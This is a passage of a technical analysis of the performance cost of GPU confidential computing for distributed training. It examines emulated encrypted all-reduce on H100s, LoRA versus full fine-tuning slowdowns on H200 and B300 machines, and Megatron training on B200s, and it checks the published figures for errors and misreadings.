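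### How the emulation worked

NVIDIA had described its protocols for confidential training on several GPUs, but according to Lee and colleagues, it had not publicly released drivers that supported this within one confidential virtual machine. As they had in Fastrack, the team ran their own encryption code outside NVIDIA's driver, using OpenSSL on the CPU and custom functions on the H100s.

Before a GPU sent gradients to another, one of these functions encrypted them, computed an authentication tag and put the result in a buffer. The receiving GPU then ran a second function to check the tag and decrypt the gradients. The team also split the data into separately tagged pieces, as Fastrack does, but used more pieces because the transfers between GPUs were about 190 times as large as those from the CPU.

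The researchers trained seven models: GraphSAGE, the image classifiers ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, two sizes of the language model BERT, and two sizes of GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI. Each GPU processed 1,024 examples per step for GraphSAGE and the ResNets, 128 for BERT, and one for GPT-2.

### A ring of three GPUs

The GPUs combined their gradients with a ring all-reduce, in which each GPU sends data only to the next one in a circle. With three GPUs, each divides its gradients into three pieces, a, b and c. GPU 0 starts with a₀, b₀ and c₀, GPU 1 with a₁, b₁ and c₁, and GPU 2 with a₂, b₂ and c₂. The goal is for every GPU to end up with the totals of all three pieces. The table shows what each GPU receives from its neighbour:

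| Step | GPU 0 receives | GPU 1 receives | GPU 2 receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter-reduce, step 1 | c₂ | a₀ | b₁ |
| Scatter-reduce, step 2 | b₁ + b₂ | c₂ + c₀ | a₀ + a₁ |
| All-gather, step 1 | Total of a | Total of b | Total of c |
| All-gather, step 2 | Total of c | Total of a | Total of b |

During scatter-reduce, each GPU adds its own values to the piece it receives and passes the sum on. After two steps, GPU 0 has the total of b, GPU 1 the total of c and GPU 2 the total of a. During all-gather, the GPUs pass these totals around the ring without changing them.

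Encryption adds work to every step. In the first step, GPU 0 encrypts a₀ for GPU 1, which must decrypt it before adding a₁. GPU 1 then encrypts the sum for GPU 2. The all-gather steps involve no addition, but the GPUs still have to decrypt and re-encrypt the data they pass on, because each pair of neighbours has its own key.

### Counting the cryptographic operations

With n GPUs, scatter-reduce and all-gather take n − 1 steps each, so an all-reduce has 2(n − 1) steps. In each step, every GPU encrypts one piece and decrypts another. If encrypting a piece and computing its tag counts as one operation, and checking the tag and decrypting the piece counts as another, each GPU performs 4(n − 1) operations per all-reduce. That makes 8 with three GPUs and 12 with four.

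A training step usually contains many all-reduces. PyTorch collects gradients in groups called buckets and starts an all-reduce as soon as a bucket is full, while the backward pass is still computing the remaining gradients. With k all-reduces per step, the number of operations on each GPU is

4k(n − 1)

For GPT-2-XL, the larger GPT-2 model, the team counted 142 all-reduces per step. On four GPUs, that gives 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations. The same formula gives these numbers for other models and machines:

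| Model | All-reduces per step | 2 GPUs | 4 GPUs | 8 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 2 | 8 | 24 | 56 |
| BERT-Large | 38 | 152 | 456 | 1,064 |
| GPT-2-XL | 142 | 568 | 1,704 | 3,976 |

The number of operations triples between two and four GPUs, but the amount of data grows more slowly because each piece is 1/n of a bucket, where n is the number of GPUs. If S is the size of all the gradients, each GPU encrypts and decrypts a total of 2S with two GPUs, 3S with four and 3.5S with eight. If encryption time depended only on the amount of data, it would be 1.5 times as long with four GPUs as with two, and 1.75 times as long with eight. It would be three times as long with four GPUs and seven times as long with eight only if each operation took the same time regardless of size.

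In the emulation, step time grew almost as fast as the number of operations. Encrypted GPT-2 steps took 2.9 times as long on four GPUs as on two, and 6.6 times as long on eight. The custom encryption functions must therefore have had a large fixed overhead, which matters when applying the results to other hardware.

### Slowdowns on two, four and eight GPUs

Lee and colleagues report these slowdown factors for a training step:

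| GPUs | Smallest | Largest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.61 (GraphSAGE) | 16.78 (GPT-2-Large) | – |
| 4 | 1.85 (GraphSAGE) | 41.64 (GPT-2-XL) or 42.36 (GPT-2-Large) | 8.68 |
| 8 | – | 81.8 (GPT-2-XL) | 11.7 |

The paper's abstract and conclusion give a worst case for four GPUs of 41.6, for GPT-2-XL, but its detailed results give 42.36, for GPT-2-Large. The difference is too small to matter in practice.

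The average of 8.68 is probably a geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme values. It can't be an ordinary mean of the seven factors, because the two GPT-2 factors alone add up to 84, which would make the mean at least 12. If it is a geometric mean, the other five factors averaged roughly 4 or 5, so GPT-2 was far from typical.

Models with many weights and little computation per step slowed down the most. The size of the gradients depends on the number of weights, not on the number of training examples. BERT-Large has about a fifth as many weights as GPT-2-XL and processed 128 examples at a time, so it exchanged less data and spent more time computing. On two GPUs, encryption and decryption took more than 93% of the time for both GPT-2 models. For the ResNets, computation still took about half of the time.

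Encrypting the input data mattered much less. On two GPUs, encrypting 1,024 images on the CPU took 8.6% of the step for ResNet-50 and 6.2% for ResNet-101. For GPT-2, the input was more than 3,000 times smaller than the data passed between GPUs.

### Trees and sharded models

NCCL can also arrange the GPUs in a tree. Each GPU adds its children's gradients to its own and passes the sum up the tree, and the totals then travel back down. Lee and colleagues conclude that a ring is better with encryption, because a GPU in the middle of a tree has to encrypt and decrypt data for a parent and two children. They estimate that such a GPU does 1.5 times as much cryptographic work as a GPU in a ring, or 3 times as much if the two directions overlap.

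The factor of 1.5 holds only for large numbers of GPUs. With four GPUs the factor is 2, because a GPU in the middle of the tree encrypts and decrypts a total of 6S, compared with 3S in a ring. However, NCCL normally runs two trees at once, each with half the data, and a GPU in the middle of one tree is at the edge of the other. Each GPU therefore encrypts and decrypts about 4S, the same as in a very large ring. A tree also needs fewer steps in sequence, which helps if each step has a fixed delay. The paper's preference for rings over a single tree makes sense when software encryption is slow, but it isn't a general rule for confidential training.

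The team reports that fully sharded training, which also sends weights between GPUs, took 21% more time on two GPUs. The baseline is presumably encrypted training in which every GPU holds the whole model, since even GraphSAGE ran 61% slower with encryption than without it. Collecting the weights once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass raises the number of cryptographic operations by about half, so a 21% increase would fit a baseline that spent a little over 40% of its time on encryption and decryption.

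### Why fewer, larger transfers help

If each operation has a large fixed cost, combining gradients into fewer all-reduces should save time. PyTorch has a setting for this, `bucket_cap_mb`, with a default of 25 MB. The team varied it for GPT-2-XL and measured how long each transfer's encryption took relative to the default. Multiplying that by the number of transfers gives the total:

| Bucket size | Transfers per step | Relative cost of each transfer | Total relative cost |
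|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 145 | 1.00 | 145 |
| 400 MB | 9 | 1.60 | 14.4 |
| Above 400 MB | 8 | 2.69 | 21.5 |

The 400 MB setting has the lowest overhead, a tenth of the default's. The larger setting needs only one fewer transfer, and each transfer has 68% more overhead.

This pattern follows from how AES-GCM works. The GPU can encrypt many blocks in parallel, so a small transfer leaves much of the GPU idle and a larger one takes little extra time. Calculating the authentication tag, at least in the team's implementation, takes longer as a bucket grows. Very large buckets also leave less communication to overlap with the backward pass, because an all-reduce can't start until its bucket is full.

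The table lists 145 transfers with the default setting, while the text gives 142. The higher number fits the model's structure. GPT-2-XL has 48 layers, and the weight matrices in each would fill about three buckets, which makes 144. The embedding matrix, which turns tokens into numbers, adds one more. The average transfer is about 43 MB, above the 25 MB limit, because a single matrix can exceed that limit.

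The 400 MB row is harder to explain. GPT-2-XL has about 1.56 billion weights, so its gradients take up 6.2 GB at four bytes each. The paper gives the average transfer in this row as about 430 MB, but nine of those add up to only 3.9 GB. Sending all the gradients would take 14 or 15 transfers of that size. At a relative cost of 1.60 each, the total would be about 23, slightly worse than the 21.5 for the larger setting. The evidence that 400 MB is the exact optimum is therefore weak, though both settings are far better than the default.

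Even with the 400 MB setting, each GPT-2-XL step took 1.62 times as long on two GPUs and 3.03 times as long on four as it did without encryption. Larger buckets remove much of the fixed overhead, but the GPUs must still encrypt all 6.2 GB of gradients and compute tags for them. With nine all-reduces, the formula gives 36 operations on two GPUs and 108 on four. The added time grew by a similar ratio, from 62% to 203% of the unencrypted step time.

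On four GPUs, the slowdown factor fell from 41.6 to 3.03, a larger improvement than expected from the table. A tenfold cut in encryption time would lower it only to about 5. The encryption may also have interfered less with the backward pass once there were fewer transfers, but the reported numbers aren't enough to confirm this.

### Software encryption on the GPU's cores

The emulation's main weakness is its slow encryption. A GPT-2 training step took 187 ms on one H100 in NVIDIA's actual confidential mode. If an unprotected GPT-2-XL step on four GPUs takes about as long, a slowdown factor of 41.6 means that encryption added roughly 7.6 seconds. Each GPU encrypted and decrypted about 18.7 GB in that time, or roughly 2.5 GB/s, while a single core of the CPU that Yang and colleagues tested could encrypt 3.36 GB/s.

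Blackwell's hardware is much faster. A reply in NVIDIA's developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* attributes Blackwell's near-full link speed to dedicated cryptography hardware. Asad and Grunseid's measurements support this. On four B200s, all-reduce speed fell from 185 to 156 GB/s with encryption on.

Running encryption on the general-purpose cores also takes computing power away from training. *Characterizing Compute-Communication Overlap in GPU-Accelerated Distributed Deep Learning* (2025) reports that even unencrypted communication slowed calculations running at the same time by up to 5.4% on an NVIDIA A100 and by 40% in one test on an AMD MI250. In Lee and colleagues' emulation, the GPU also had to run the encryption functions, so it had even less spare capacity in which to hide the exchange.

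The team did check their emulation against real hardware, but only on one GPU:

| Model | Emulation | H100 in confidential mode | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 607 ms | 601 ms | 1.0% |
| BERT | 422 ms | 415 ms | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 | 183 ms | 187 ms | −2.1% |

The close match is good evidence that the emulation handles traffic between CPU and GPU realistically. It is almost no evidence about the encryption between GPUs, because the comparison used a single GPU, which exchanges no gradients. GPT-2 also sends so little input that its step time would have matched even if the encryption functions were far too slow. The part of the emulation that accounts for over 93% of GPT-2's step time was therefore never compared with real hardware.

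### GPT-2 with one sentence at a time

The GPT-2 tests also used unusually little training data per step. Each GPU processed one sentence from CrowS-Pairs, a collection of short sentences for measuring social bias in language models. If a sentence has 20 tokens, the arithmetic for GPT-2-XL takes less than half a millisecond on a GPU that sustains 500 trillion operations per second. The GPUs then exchange 6.2 GB of gradients, the same amount as after a batch of thousands of sentences.

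Lee and colleagues attribute the batch size to the GPU's limited memory. But at the usual 16 bytes per weight, the training state of GPT-2-XL takes up only about 25 GB, and an H100 has at least 80 GB, so each batch should have had room for many more short sentences.

With a more typical batch of 32,768 tokens per GPU, the arithmetic would take about 0.6 seconds. If the rest of the step and the encryption took as long as before, the slowdown factor would fall from 41.6 to about 10. That is still very large, so the batch size explains only part of the result, and the slow encryption explains most of the rest.

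### The case for a stricter threat model

In a later version of the paper, Lee and colleagues respond to the objection that NVIDIA already offers Protected PCIe, which has little effect on performance. They argue that Protected PCIe requires trusting the links and switches between the GPUs, while their approach requires trusting only the CPU and GPU packages. They also point out that Protected PCIe requires all eight GPUs, although many research groups and cloud customers use fewer because the hardware is so expensive.

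Encrypting the gradients in software is one way to protect them on a Hopper machine. The emulation gives an idea of how much this might slow training, though better-written encryption functions could be much faster.

But the slowdown factors under the stricter threat model don't predict Blackwell's performance, because Blackwell meets much the same requirement with dedicated hardware. Each exchange still has a fixed delay on that hardware, but it is far smaller. Verma and Drean put it at 10 to 15 µs, or about 2 ms per step for GPT-2-XL's 145 all-reduces. At the all-reduce speeds measured on four B200s, encryption would add roughly another 10 ms to sending the gradients. Even if none of this overlapped with computing, it would add about 12 ms to the step, compared with 7.6 seconds in the emulation.

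Larger buckets could still help on Blackwell, but much less. Going from 145 all-reduces to 9 would save about 2 ms in fixed delays, and the loss of overlap could cancel that out. When training steps are short, it makes sense to try a few bucket sizes rather than assume that 400 MB is best. Gradient accumulation also helps with data parallelism, because the GPUs then exchange gradients only once for several small batches.

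The models' ranking by slowdown probably carries over to other hardware better than the slowdown factors do. A model with many weights and a small batch has to exchange a lot of data after little computation, so less of the encryption time can overlap with computation. GPT-2 with one sentence per GPU is an extreme case on any hardware.

### How the 41-fold figure spread

The abstract of the paper's first version, from January 2025, gives an average slowdown of 8 times and a maximum of 41.6 times "with four GPU TEEs". It doesn't mention that the encryption was emulated, which is clear only from the description of the experiments. Readers who see only the abstract could easily mistake the figures for measurements of NVIDIA's confidential mode.

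The blog post *GPU Confidential Computing* makes this mistake by presenting the 41.6-fold slowdown as a measurement on the same class of hardware as an inference benchmark with less than 7% overhead. Its subtitle attributes both figures to "the same hardware", and the text states that "both numbers are real". The 7% figure comes from a real H100 in confidential computing mode, but the 41.6-fold figure comes from the emulation.

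The post then tries to reproduce the slowdown with a calculation. It assumes that gradients move between GPUs at 4 GB/s, the speed at which NVIDIA says a CPU can encrypt data for a GPU. For a model with a billion weights on four GPUs, sending the 3 GB needed for each exchange would then take 750 ms. However, the CPU doesn't encrypt this traffic on Blackwell, and it didn't in the emulation. At the 156 GB/s that Asad and Grunseid measured on B200s, sending 3 GB would take about 19 ms.

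A user in the forum thread on Blackwell's NVLink encryption shows a similar misunderstanding, mentioning the "huge overheads" of NVLink encryption on Hopper, although Protected PCIe does not encrypt NVLink traffic. Verma and Drean describe the study more accurately, saying that it is the only earlier paper on multi-GPU Hopper systems and that it used "emulated drivers".

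## What does fine-tuning cost, and why does LoRA lose more?

On real eight-GPU machines, confidential mode cut throughput by about a fifth for full fine-tuning and by almost a third for LoRA. These results, which Verma and Drean published in June 2026, appear to be the only published figures for fine-tuning on several GPUs in this mode.

LoRA loses more performance than full fine-tuning even though it does less arithmetic and exchanges far smaller gradients. Verma and Drean attribute this to overhead that is roughly the same per training step with either method, so it makes up a larger share of a LoRA step, which has less computation. That fits their results for one of the two models fairly well. For the other, LoRA probably added more delay per step than full fine-tuning did, unless the two runs used different batch sizes.

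### Four recipes on H200 and B300 machines

Verma and Drean fine-tuned Google's Gemma 4 31B on eight H200s and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s. Both machines used Intel TDX. They used NeMo AutoModel, an NVIDIA training library with ready-made configurations called recipes. They ran each recipe once with confidential mode on and once with it off, and took the median throughput after a warm-up, typically over 80 to 100 steps.

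| Model | GPUs | Method | Throughput loss | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Eight H200s | LoRA | 32.3% | 1.48 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Eight H200s | Full fine-tuning | 18.0% | 1.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Eight B300s | LoRA | 29.7% | 1.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Eight B300s | Full fine-tuning | 21.0% | 1.27 |

The results come from one run per mode, so their run-to-run variation is unknown. Asad and Grunseid saw differences of about two percentage points between single runs in their inference tests. That is too small to explain the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning, which is 14.3 points for Gemma and 8.7 for Llama. The table doesn't show whether Hopper or Blackwell loses more, because each machine trained a different model.

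Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, which sells confidential inference and also offers containers in which customers can run their own training. Tinfoil therefore has an interest in making the overhead look acceptable. But these losses are much larger than NVIDIA's claim of "nearly identical throughput" would suggest, so there is little reason to suspect that Tinfoil understated them.

A median also leaves out occasional slow steps, such as those that save a checkpoint. This favours full fine-tuning in the comparison, because it has far more to save than LoRA. At 14 bytes per weight, Gemma's training state is 434 GB, or 54 GB per GPU. Copying it off the GPUs would take 5 to 16 seconds at the confidential speeds of 10 and 3.5 GB/s, instead of about one second without protection. If a run saved every 100 steps and each step took a second, the slower copying would add roughly 4% to 14% to its running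 time.

### What LoRA skips and what it adds

Full fine-tuning takes six operations per weight and token: two for the forward pass, two to carry the error signal back to earlier layers, and two to compute the weight's gradient. LoRA skips the last two for the frozen weights, but it still has to carry the error signal through every layer that has trainable adapters below it. It therefore needs about four operations, or two thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning.

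The adapters themselves need very little arithmetic. Where a layer normally multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, LoRA computes

y = Wx + BAx

LoRA freezes the model's original weights and trains pairs of small matrices, A and B. For an input x, a layer with frozen weights W computes Wx + BAx, usually with a scaling factor on the second term. A and B are narrow matrices whose shared dimension, the rank, is often 8 or 16. For a 70-billion-weight model at rank 16, they contain about 0.3% as many numbers as the frozen weights.

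They take much longer to run than that percentage suggests. *LoRAFusion* (2025), a paper on speeding up LoRA, explains that an H100 has to do about 295 operations per byte it reads from memory to keep its arithmetic units busy. Multiplying by A at rank 16 involves only about 16, so the GPU spends most of that time waiting for memory. In the paper's measurements, the original multiplication by W took 59% of the forward pass and 60% of the backward pass, and LoRA's additional operations took the rest.

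LoRA also adds kernel launches. A simple implementation needs about three more per weight matrix in the forward pass (two small multiplications and an addition) and five more in the backward pass. LoRA skips one launch per matrix because it doesn't compute the frozen weights' gradient. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers with seven large matrices each, so adapters on all of them would add about 3,900 launches per step. At 12 to 31 µs each, the range of Asad and Grunseid's launch figures, these would take the CPU 0.05 to 0.12 seconds.

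Fused kernels can reduce the number of kernel launches. NVIDIA's *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning (PEFT) with NeMo Automodel* shows a LoRA setup for a small Llama model, with adapters on every matching linear layer and an optimized Triton kernel. Triton's own software overhead can offset part of the gain from fewer launches. Verma and Drean don't state whether their LoRA runs used this kernel.

Even with the same number of launches, LoRA makes the GPU more likely to run out of queued work and have to wait for the CPU. LoRA skips some long multiplications, during which the CPU could have queued more work, and adds short ones. *PLoRA* (2025) reports that LoRA fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model left much of an A100 GPU's computing capacity unused. Slower launches are more likely to delay an underused GPU because it has little queued work to do in the meantime.

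### Does an equal delay per step explain the gap?

Verma and Drean didn't test their explanation, but their results allow a rough check. Suppose confidential mode adds the same number of seconds to a LoRA step as to a full fine-tuning step. The step times without confidential mode must then have this ratio:

LoRA step / full step = (s_full − 1) / (s_LoRA − 1)

where s is the slowdown factor. For Gemma, that gives 0.22 / 0.477, or 0.46. For Llama it is 0.266 / 0.422, or 0.63. The arithmetic alone would give a ratio of about 0.67.

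Llama's ratio of 0.63 is close to 0.67, and two percentage points of variation in each throughput loss would more than account for the difference. The same variation would raise Gemma's ratio to at most 0.57. An equal delay can therefore explain Gemma's losses only if something other than the skipped arithmetic shortened its LoRA steps.

Real LoRA steps may well take longer than their arithmetic alone suggests. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that LoRA had about 15% lower throughput than full fine-tuning at the same batch size on eight H100s, which makes a LoRA step about 1.18 times as long. *LoRAFusion*'s percentages imply a similar ratio of about 1.12 for the large matrix multiplications and their adapters, if time on the original multiplications is proportional to their arithmetic.

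The next table turns the calculation around. For each possible ratio of step times, it shows how much time confidential mode must have added to a LoRA step, compared with what it added to a full one:

| LoRA step / full step | Basis | Added time, Gemma | Added time, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | Arithmetic alone | 1.45 times | 1.06 times |
| 0.75 | Arithmetic, if the forward pass runs twice to save memory | 1.63 times | 1.19 times |
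| 1.12 | Timings in *LoRAFusion* | 2.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 1.18 | Throughput in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* | 2.6 times | 1.9 times |

In every row, confidential mode adds more time to the LoRA step than to the full one, so treating the two delays as equal is at best an approximation. The extra launches and the shorter kernels could both explain the difference. Verma and Drean published only percentages for these runs, not the step times in seconds, which would show directly how much each method was delayed.

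Traffic between the GPUs probably doesn't explain the gap. Full fine-tuning of either model needs more memory than one GPU has, so the program has to split the training state across GPUs. NVIDIA has separate recipes for tensor parallelism, which suggests that the ones Verma and Drean used shard the weights instead. With sharding, full fine-tuning collects the weights twice per step and sends gradients of about the same total size once. LoRA also collects the weights twice, but its gradients are tiny, so it sends about two thirds as much data. It also does about two thirds as much arithmetic, so if confidential mode only made this traffic slower per byte, both methods would have similar slowdown factors.

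Fixed delays are a more likely cause than encryption between the GPUs. The largest of the four losses occurred on the H200s, and encryption between GPUs can't explain it because Hopper's links carry plaintext. The fixed delays include a small one that confidential mode adds to each exchange between GPUs on both generations.

### The missing batch sizes

Verma and Drean name their recipes but don't give the batch sizes or sequence lengths. Each comparison between confidential mode on and off is still fair, since both runs used the same recipe. Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning is less certain, because the two recipes may process different amounts of data per step. If Gemma's LoRA recipe used about 30% fewer tokens per step than its full recipe, that alone would lower the ratio of step times from 0.67 to 0.46.

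Both Llama recipes have "squad" in their names, which suggests that they train on SQuAD, a collection of questions about short Wikipedia passages. NVIDIA's *Gemma 4* documentation lists MedPix, a collection of medical images with text, as the training data for the Gemma LoRA recipe. The images are unlikely to cause much delay, since even a one-megapixel image stored as 32-bit numbers is only 12 MB and would reach the GPU in 1 to 3 ms at 4 to 10 GB/s.

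Another NVIDIA guide, also titled *Gemma 4*, fine-tunes the same 31-billion-parameter model to read photographed receipts. It uses a batch of only eight examples, and each GPU processes one at a time. If Verma and Drean's recipes had similar settings, their training steps were short and their performance losses are near the upper end of what to expect.

The length of the examples could matter even more. At 500 trillion operations per second, the arithmetic for full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-weight model takes about 0.17 seconds with one 200-token example per GPU, and 3.4 seconds with one 4,096-token example. If confidential mode added a 0.1-second delay per step that didn't overlap with the arithmetic, the delay would equal about 60% of the arithmetic time in the first case and 3% in the second. So the four slowdown factors are useful warnings for runs with small batches, but they may greatly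 overstate the overhead for long documents or large batches.

### Choosing a method for a confidential run

Confidential mode makes LoRA less attractive relative to full fine-tuning. Dividing LoRA's slowdown factor by that of full fine-tuning shows that LoRA's relative running time rose by 21% for Gemma and 12% for Llama. This calculation doesn't require the step times, which are unknown.

LoRA may still be faster than full fine-tuning in confidential mode. If a Gemma LoRA step normally takes 0.67 times as long as a full fine-tuning step, it takes 0.81 times as long in confidential mode. If it normally takes 1.18 times as long, it takes 1.42 times as long in confidential mode. LoRA's main advantage is usually lower memory use, which confidential mode barely affects. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* found that LoRA's peak memory use was about 40% lower with small batches.

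The memory savings can also make multi-GPU training unnecessary. Llama 3.3 70B's frozen weights take up 140 GB in 16-bit format, about half the memory of a B300. Gemma's take up 62 GB, which fits in the 141 GB of one H200. A LoRA run with modest batches might therefore fit on a single GPU. No data would then cross between GPUs, and on Blackwell, launches would be faster than in a multi-GPU virtual machine.

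This suits the way people often use LoRA. According to *PLoRA*, they rarely train just one configuration, so eight GPUs could try eight settings in separate confidential virtual machines. *PLoRA* itself trains several adapters together on one shared copy of the frozen model, which gives the GPU more work at a time. A single large run could instead keep a full copy of the frozen weights on every GPU, so that the GPUs exchange only the adapters' gradients, about 0.4 GB for a 70-billion-weight model at rank 16. Nobody appears to have measured any of these options in confidential mode, but a short test of each would be cheap.

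If a dataset's examples are short, packing several into one sequence has much the same effect as using a larger batch, and it wastes less computation on padding.

### Other fine-tuning runs in confidential mode

Two earlier papers looked at LoRA on a single H100. Tan and Mi's *Performance Analysis and Optimization of NVIDIA H100 Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (2024) covered PEFT, a library for LoRA and similar methods, and two inference programs. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* reports, without giving numbers, that Tan and Mi found that encrypting traffic between CPU and GPU lowered throughput, and that they proposed running several encryption workers in the background.

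Both researchers also worked on PipeLLM, which reports figures for the same library. Tan and colleagues measured the 36.2% loss for OPT-30B described earlier during one pass over about 6,000 conversations. The loss is similar to Gemma's 32.3%, and the models are almost the same size, but the causes are different. OPT-30B's frozen weights had to be copied repeatedly from CPU memory to the GPU, while Gemma's could stay on the GPUs, so PipeLLM's early encryption would do little for a run like Gemma's.

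Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion weights, is the largest model with a documented confidential post-training run. Verma and Drean worked on it with Workshop Labs but give no overhead figure. Full fine-tuning with Adam would need about 16 TB of memory at 16 bytes per weight, and eight H200s have 1.1 TB. If the run used one machine without extensive offloading, it must have trained only a small part of the model.

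Cloud customers have been able to rent machines for confidential fine-tuning since at least September 2024, when Microsoft made Azure's confidential H100 virtual machines generally available. Hande's announcement, *General Availability* (2024), recommends them for inference and for training or fine-tuning small to medium-sized models, such as the speech recognizer Whisper and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Published measurements of the overhead of fine-tuning on such a service are hard to find. As of 19 November 2026, Tinfoil had published no new training results since its June benchmarks.

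### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, now a standard part of post-training, alternates between two kinds of work. The model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and a training step then makes the better answers more likely. No published measurement appears to cover this whole cycle in confidential mode, but the results for its two main parts give a rough idea. If generation normally takes up a share g of the time and training the rest, then

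s = g · s_generation + (1 − g) · s_training

This assumes that the two don't overlap and that scoring takes no time. How much generation slows down depends heavily on the software. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured a 1.1% throughput loss for answers of 2,048 tokens, using a version of the inference program SGLang adapted to confidential mode. On eight B300s, Verma and Drean measured a 32% loss with vLLM, without such changes, serving 128 requests at once. The models differed too, so the software isn't the only possible cause.

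If generation takes 70% of the time, the whole cycle would slow down by a factor of about 1.07 with the faster generation and full fine-tuning of Gemma, and by 1.47 with the slower generation and Gemma's LoRA run. These figures are only illustrative, because the inputs come from different models and machines.

Longer answers should reduce the loss. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, it fell from 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens to 1.1% for 2,048, because most of the overhead came from reading the prompt. But answers vary in length, and a program that waits for the whole batch generates the last few in a nearly empty batch, which is when unadapted software does worst. In Verma and Drean's test, vLLM's time between tokens more than doubled with a single short request, whereas Asad and Grunseid's setup showed no measurable loss with one request at a time.

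After each update, the program must also send the new weights to the generating copy of the model. If it sends them through CPU memory, a 70-billion-weight model split across eight GPUs requires each GPU to send 17.5 GB and receive 17.5 GB. That would take 3.5 to 10 seconds in confidential mode and 0.7 seconds otherwise. Direct transfers between GPUs avoid this path. LoRA has an advantage here because the program only needs to send the adapters, which takes a fraction of a second even through CPU memory.

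## What does large-model training on eight GPUs cost?

On eight B200s, confidential mode made training steps 11% to 24% longer. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured this with two models of just over 40 billion weights. Their link measurements show that encrypted traffic between the GPUs can't explain the whole slowdown in one of their three runs, and leave it uncertain whether it can in the other two. They nevertheless attribute all of the slowdown to that traffic.

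### Three runs with Megatron

The team used Megatron-core, NVIDIA's library for training large language models, to train both models with confidential mode on and off, on the same machine and disk. One model is dense, which means it uses all 41 billion weights for every token. Tensor parallelism split each of its layers across all eight GPUs. The other is a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion weights. It used expert parallelism, which places different subnetworks (experts) on each GPU. The GPUs send each token to the experts that process it through an all-to-all, an exchange in which each GPU sends different data to every other GPU.

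| Run | Step, mode off | Step, mode on | Slowdown factor | Throughput loss | A 30-day run becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41B dense, bf16 | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 1.13 | 11.7% | 34 days |
| 41B dense, FP8 | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 1.24 | 19.4% | 37 days |
| 43B mixture-of-experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 1.11 | 10.0% | 33 days |

The bf16 format uses 16 bits per number, and FP8 uses 8. The paper's summary reports a training overhead of 10 to 13%, but that range leaves out the FP8 run.

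FP8 should make training faster, because Blackwell GPUs can multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Here it was 4% slower than bf16 even with confidential mode off, so this FP8 setup was probably not well tuned. The paper compares FP8's slowdown of "1.24×" with "1.04× non-CC". The 1.04 is the ratio of FP8 time to bf16 time with confidential mode off in both runs, not a comparison of the mode on and off. With the mode on, that ratio was 1.14. Asad and Grunseid recommend bf16 for confidential training on eight GPUs, and it was clearly the better choice for their model. FP8 could be the better choice for a run in which it normally saves a lot of time.

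Asad and Grunseid don't give the batch size, but it can be estimated from the 627 trillion operations per second they report for the bf16 run. If that is the speed of each GPU, as Megatron normally reports it, the eight GPUs performed about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations per step. At six operations per weight per token, that is a large batch of roughly 280,000 tokens. The machine would process about 1.7 billion tokens a day with confidential computing mode off and 1.5 billion with it on. At either rate, a trillion tokens would take more than a year and a half, so a machine like this is better suited to further training an existing model than to training a large one from scratch.

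### How much slower the links become

Asad and Grunseid also tested the links between four of the B200s:

| Test | Mode off | Mode on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes by the GPUs' copy engines, combined | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | 11% lower |
| Writes by the GPUs' cores, combined | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | 18% lower |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 16% lower |
| All-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 13% lower |
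| Delay of a short write | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 3.9 times |

The paper prints a 10% fall for both the all-reduce and the all-to-all, but its own speeds give 16% and 13%.

The speeds in the first two rows are too high for a single GPU. *Zero-SM NCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, lists 900 GB/s in each direction for a B200. The speeds in those rows are probably sums over the 12 possible pairs of sender and receiver. If so, the copy engines' speeds would be about 770 and 690 GB/s per pair.

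The all-reduce speed is surprisingly low. *Demystifying NVSHMEM* (2026), a study of communication libraries, reports 398 GB/s for an ordinary ring all-reduce within one machine. The speed here may be lower because NVIDIA's test program prints an average over many message sizes, and small messages never reach full speed. If so, the 16% fall would include fixed delays as well as slower transfer of large messages.

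Verma and Drean found a smaller effect for large transfers. In their tests, B300s with encrypted links kept 89% of normal speed, and H200s with unencrypted links kept 94%. Someone replying in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* had promised that performance would "not degrade" on Blackwell. The losses are modest, but they would noticeably slow a training run that spends much of its time communicating.

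Every exchange also takes a little longer, regardless of its size. Verma and Drean measured 10 to 15 µs of extra delay on Blackwell for messages of up to 1 MB, and 9 to 13 µs on Hopper. Asad and Grunseid, using different machines, found a similar delay of 10.8 µs for short writes. This is a large increase for a tiny message, since a user in the forum thread *Inter-GPU Latency on B200 Higher Than on Hopper* got an 8-byte all-reduce down to about 3 µs on eight B200s and 2.3 µs on eight H200s.

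Encrypting the links can't be the main source of this delay, because Hopper has nearly the same delay without encrypting them. Verma and Drean attribute it to bookkeeping by the GPU's secure firmware, but couldn't confirm this because the firmware is closed. An exchange between GPUs usually begins with a kernel launch, and launches also take at least 12 µs longer in confidential mode. The two delays may be partly the same, so adding them could count some of the delay twice.

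### Can slower links explain the whole slowdown?

A slower exchange lengthens a training step only if the GPUs have to wait for it. Communication that delays the step in this way is called exposed. If all of a slowdown comes from slower links, the exposed communication must have taken up this share of the original step:

share = (s − 1) / (r − 1)

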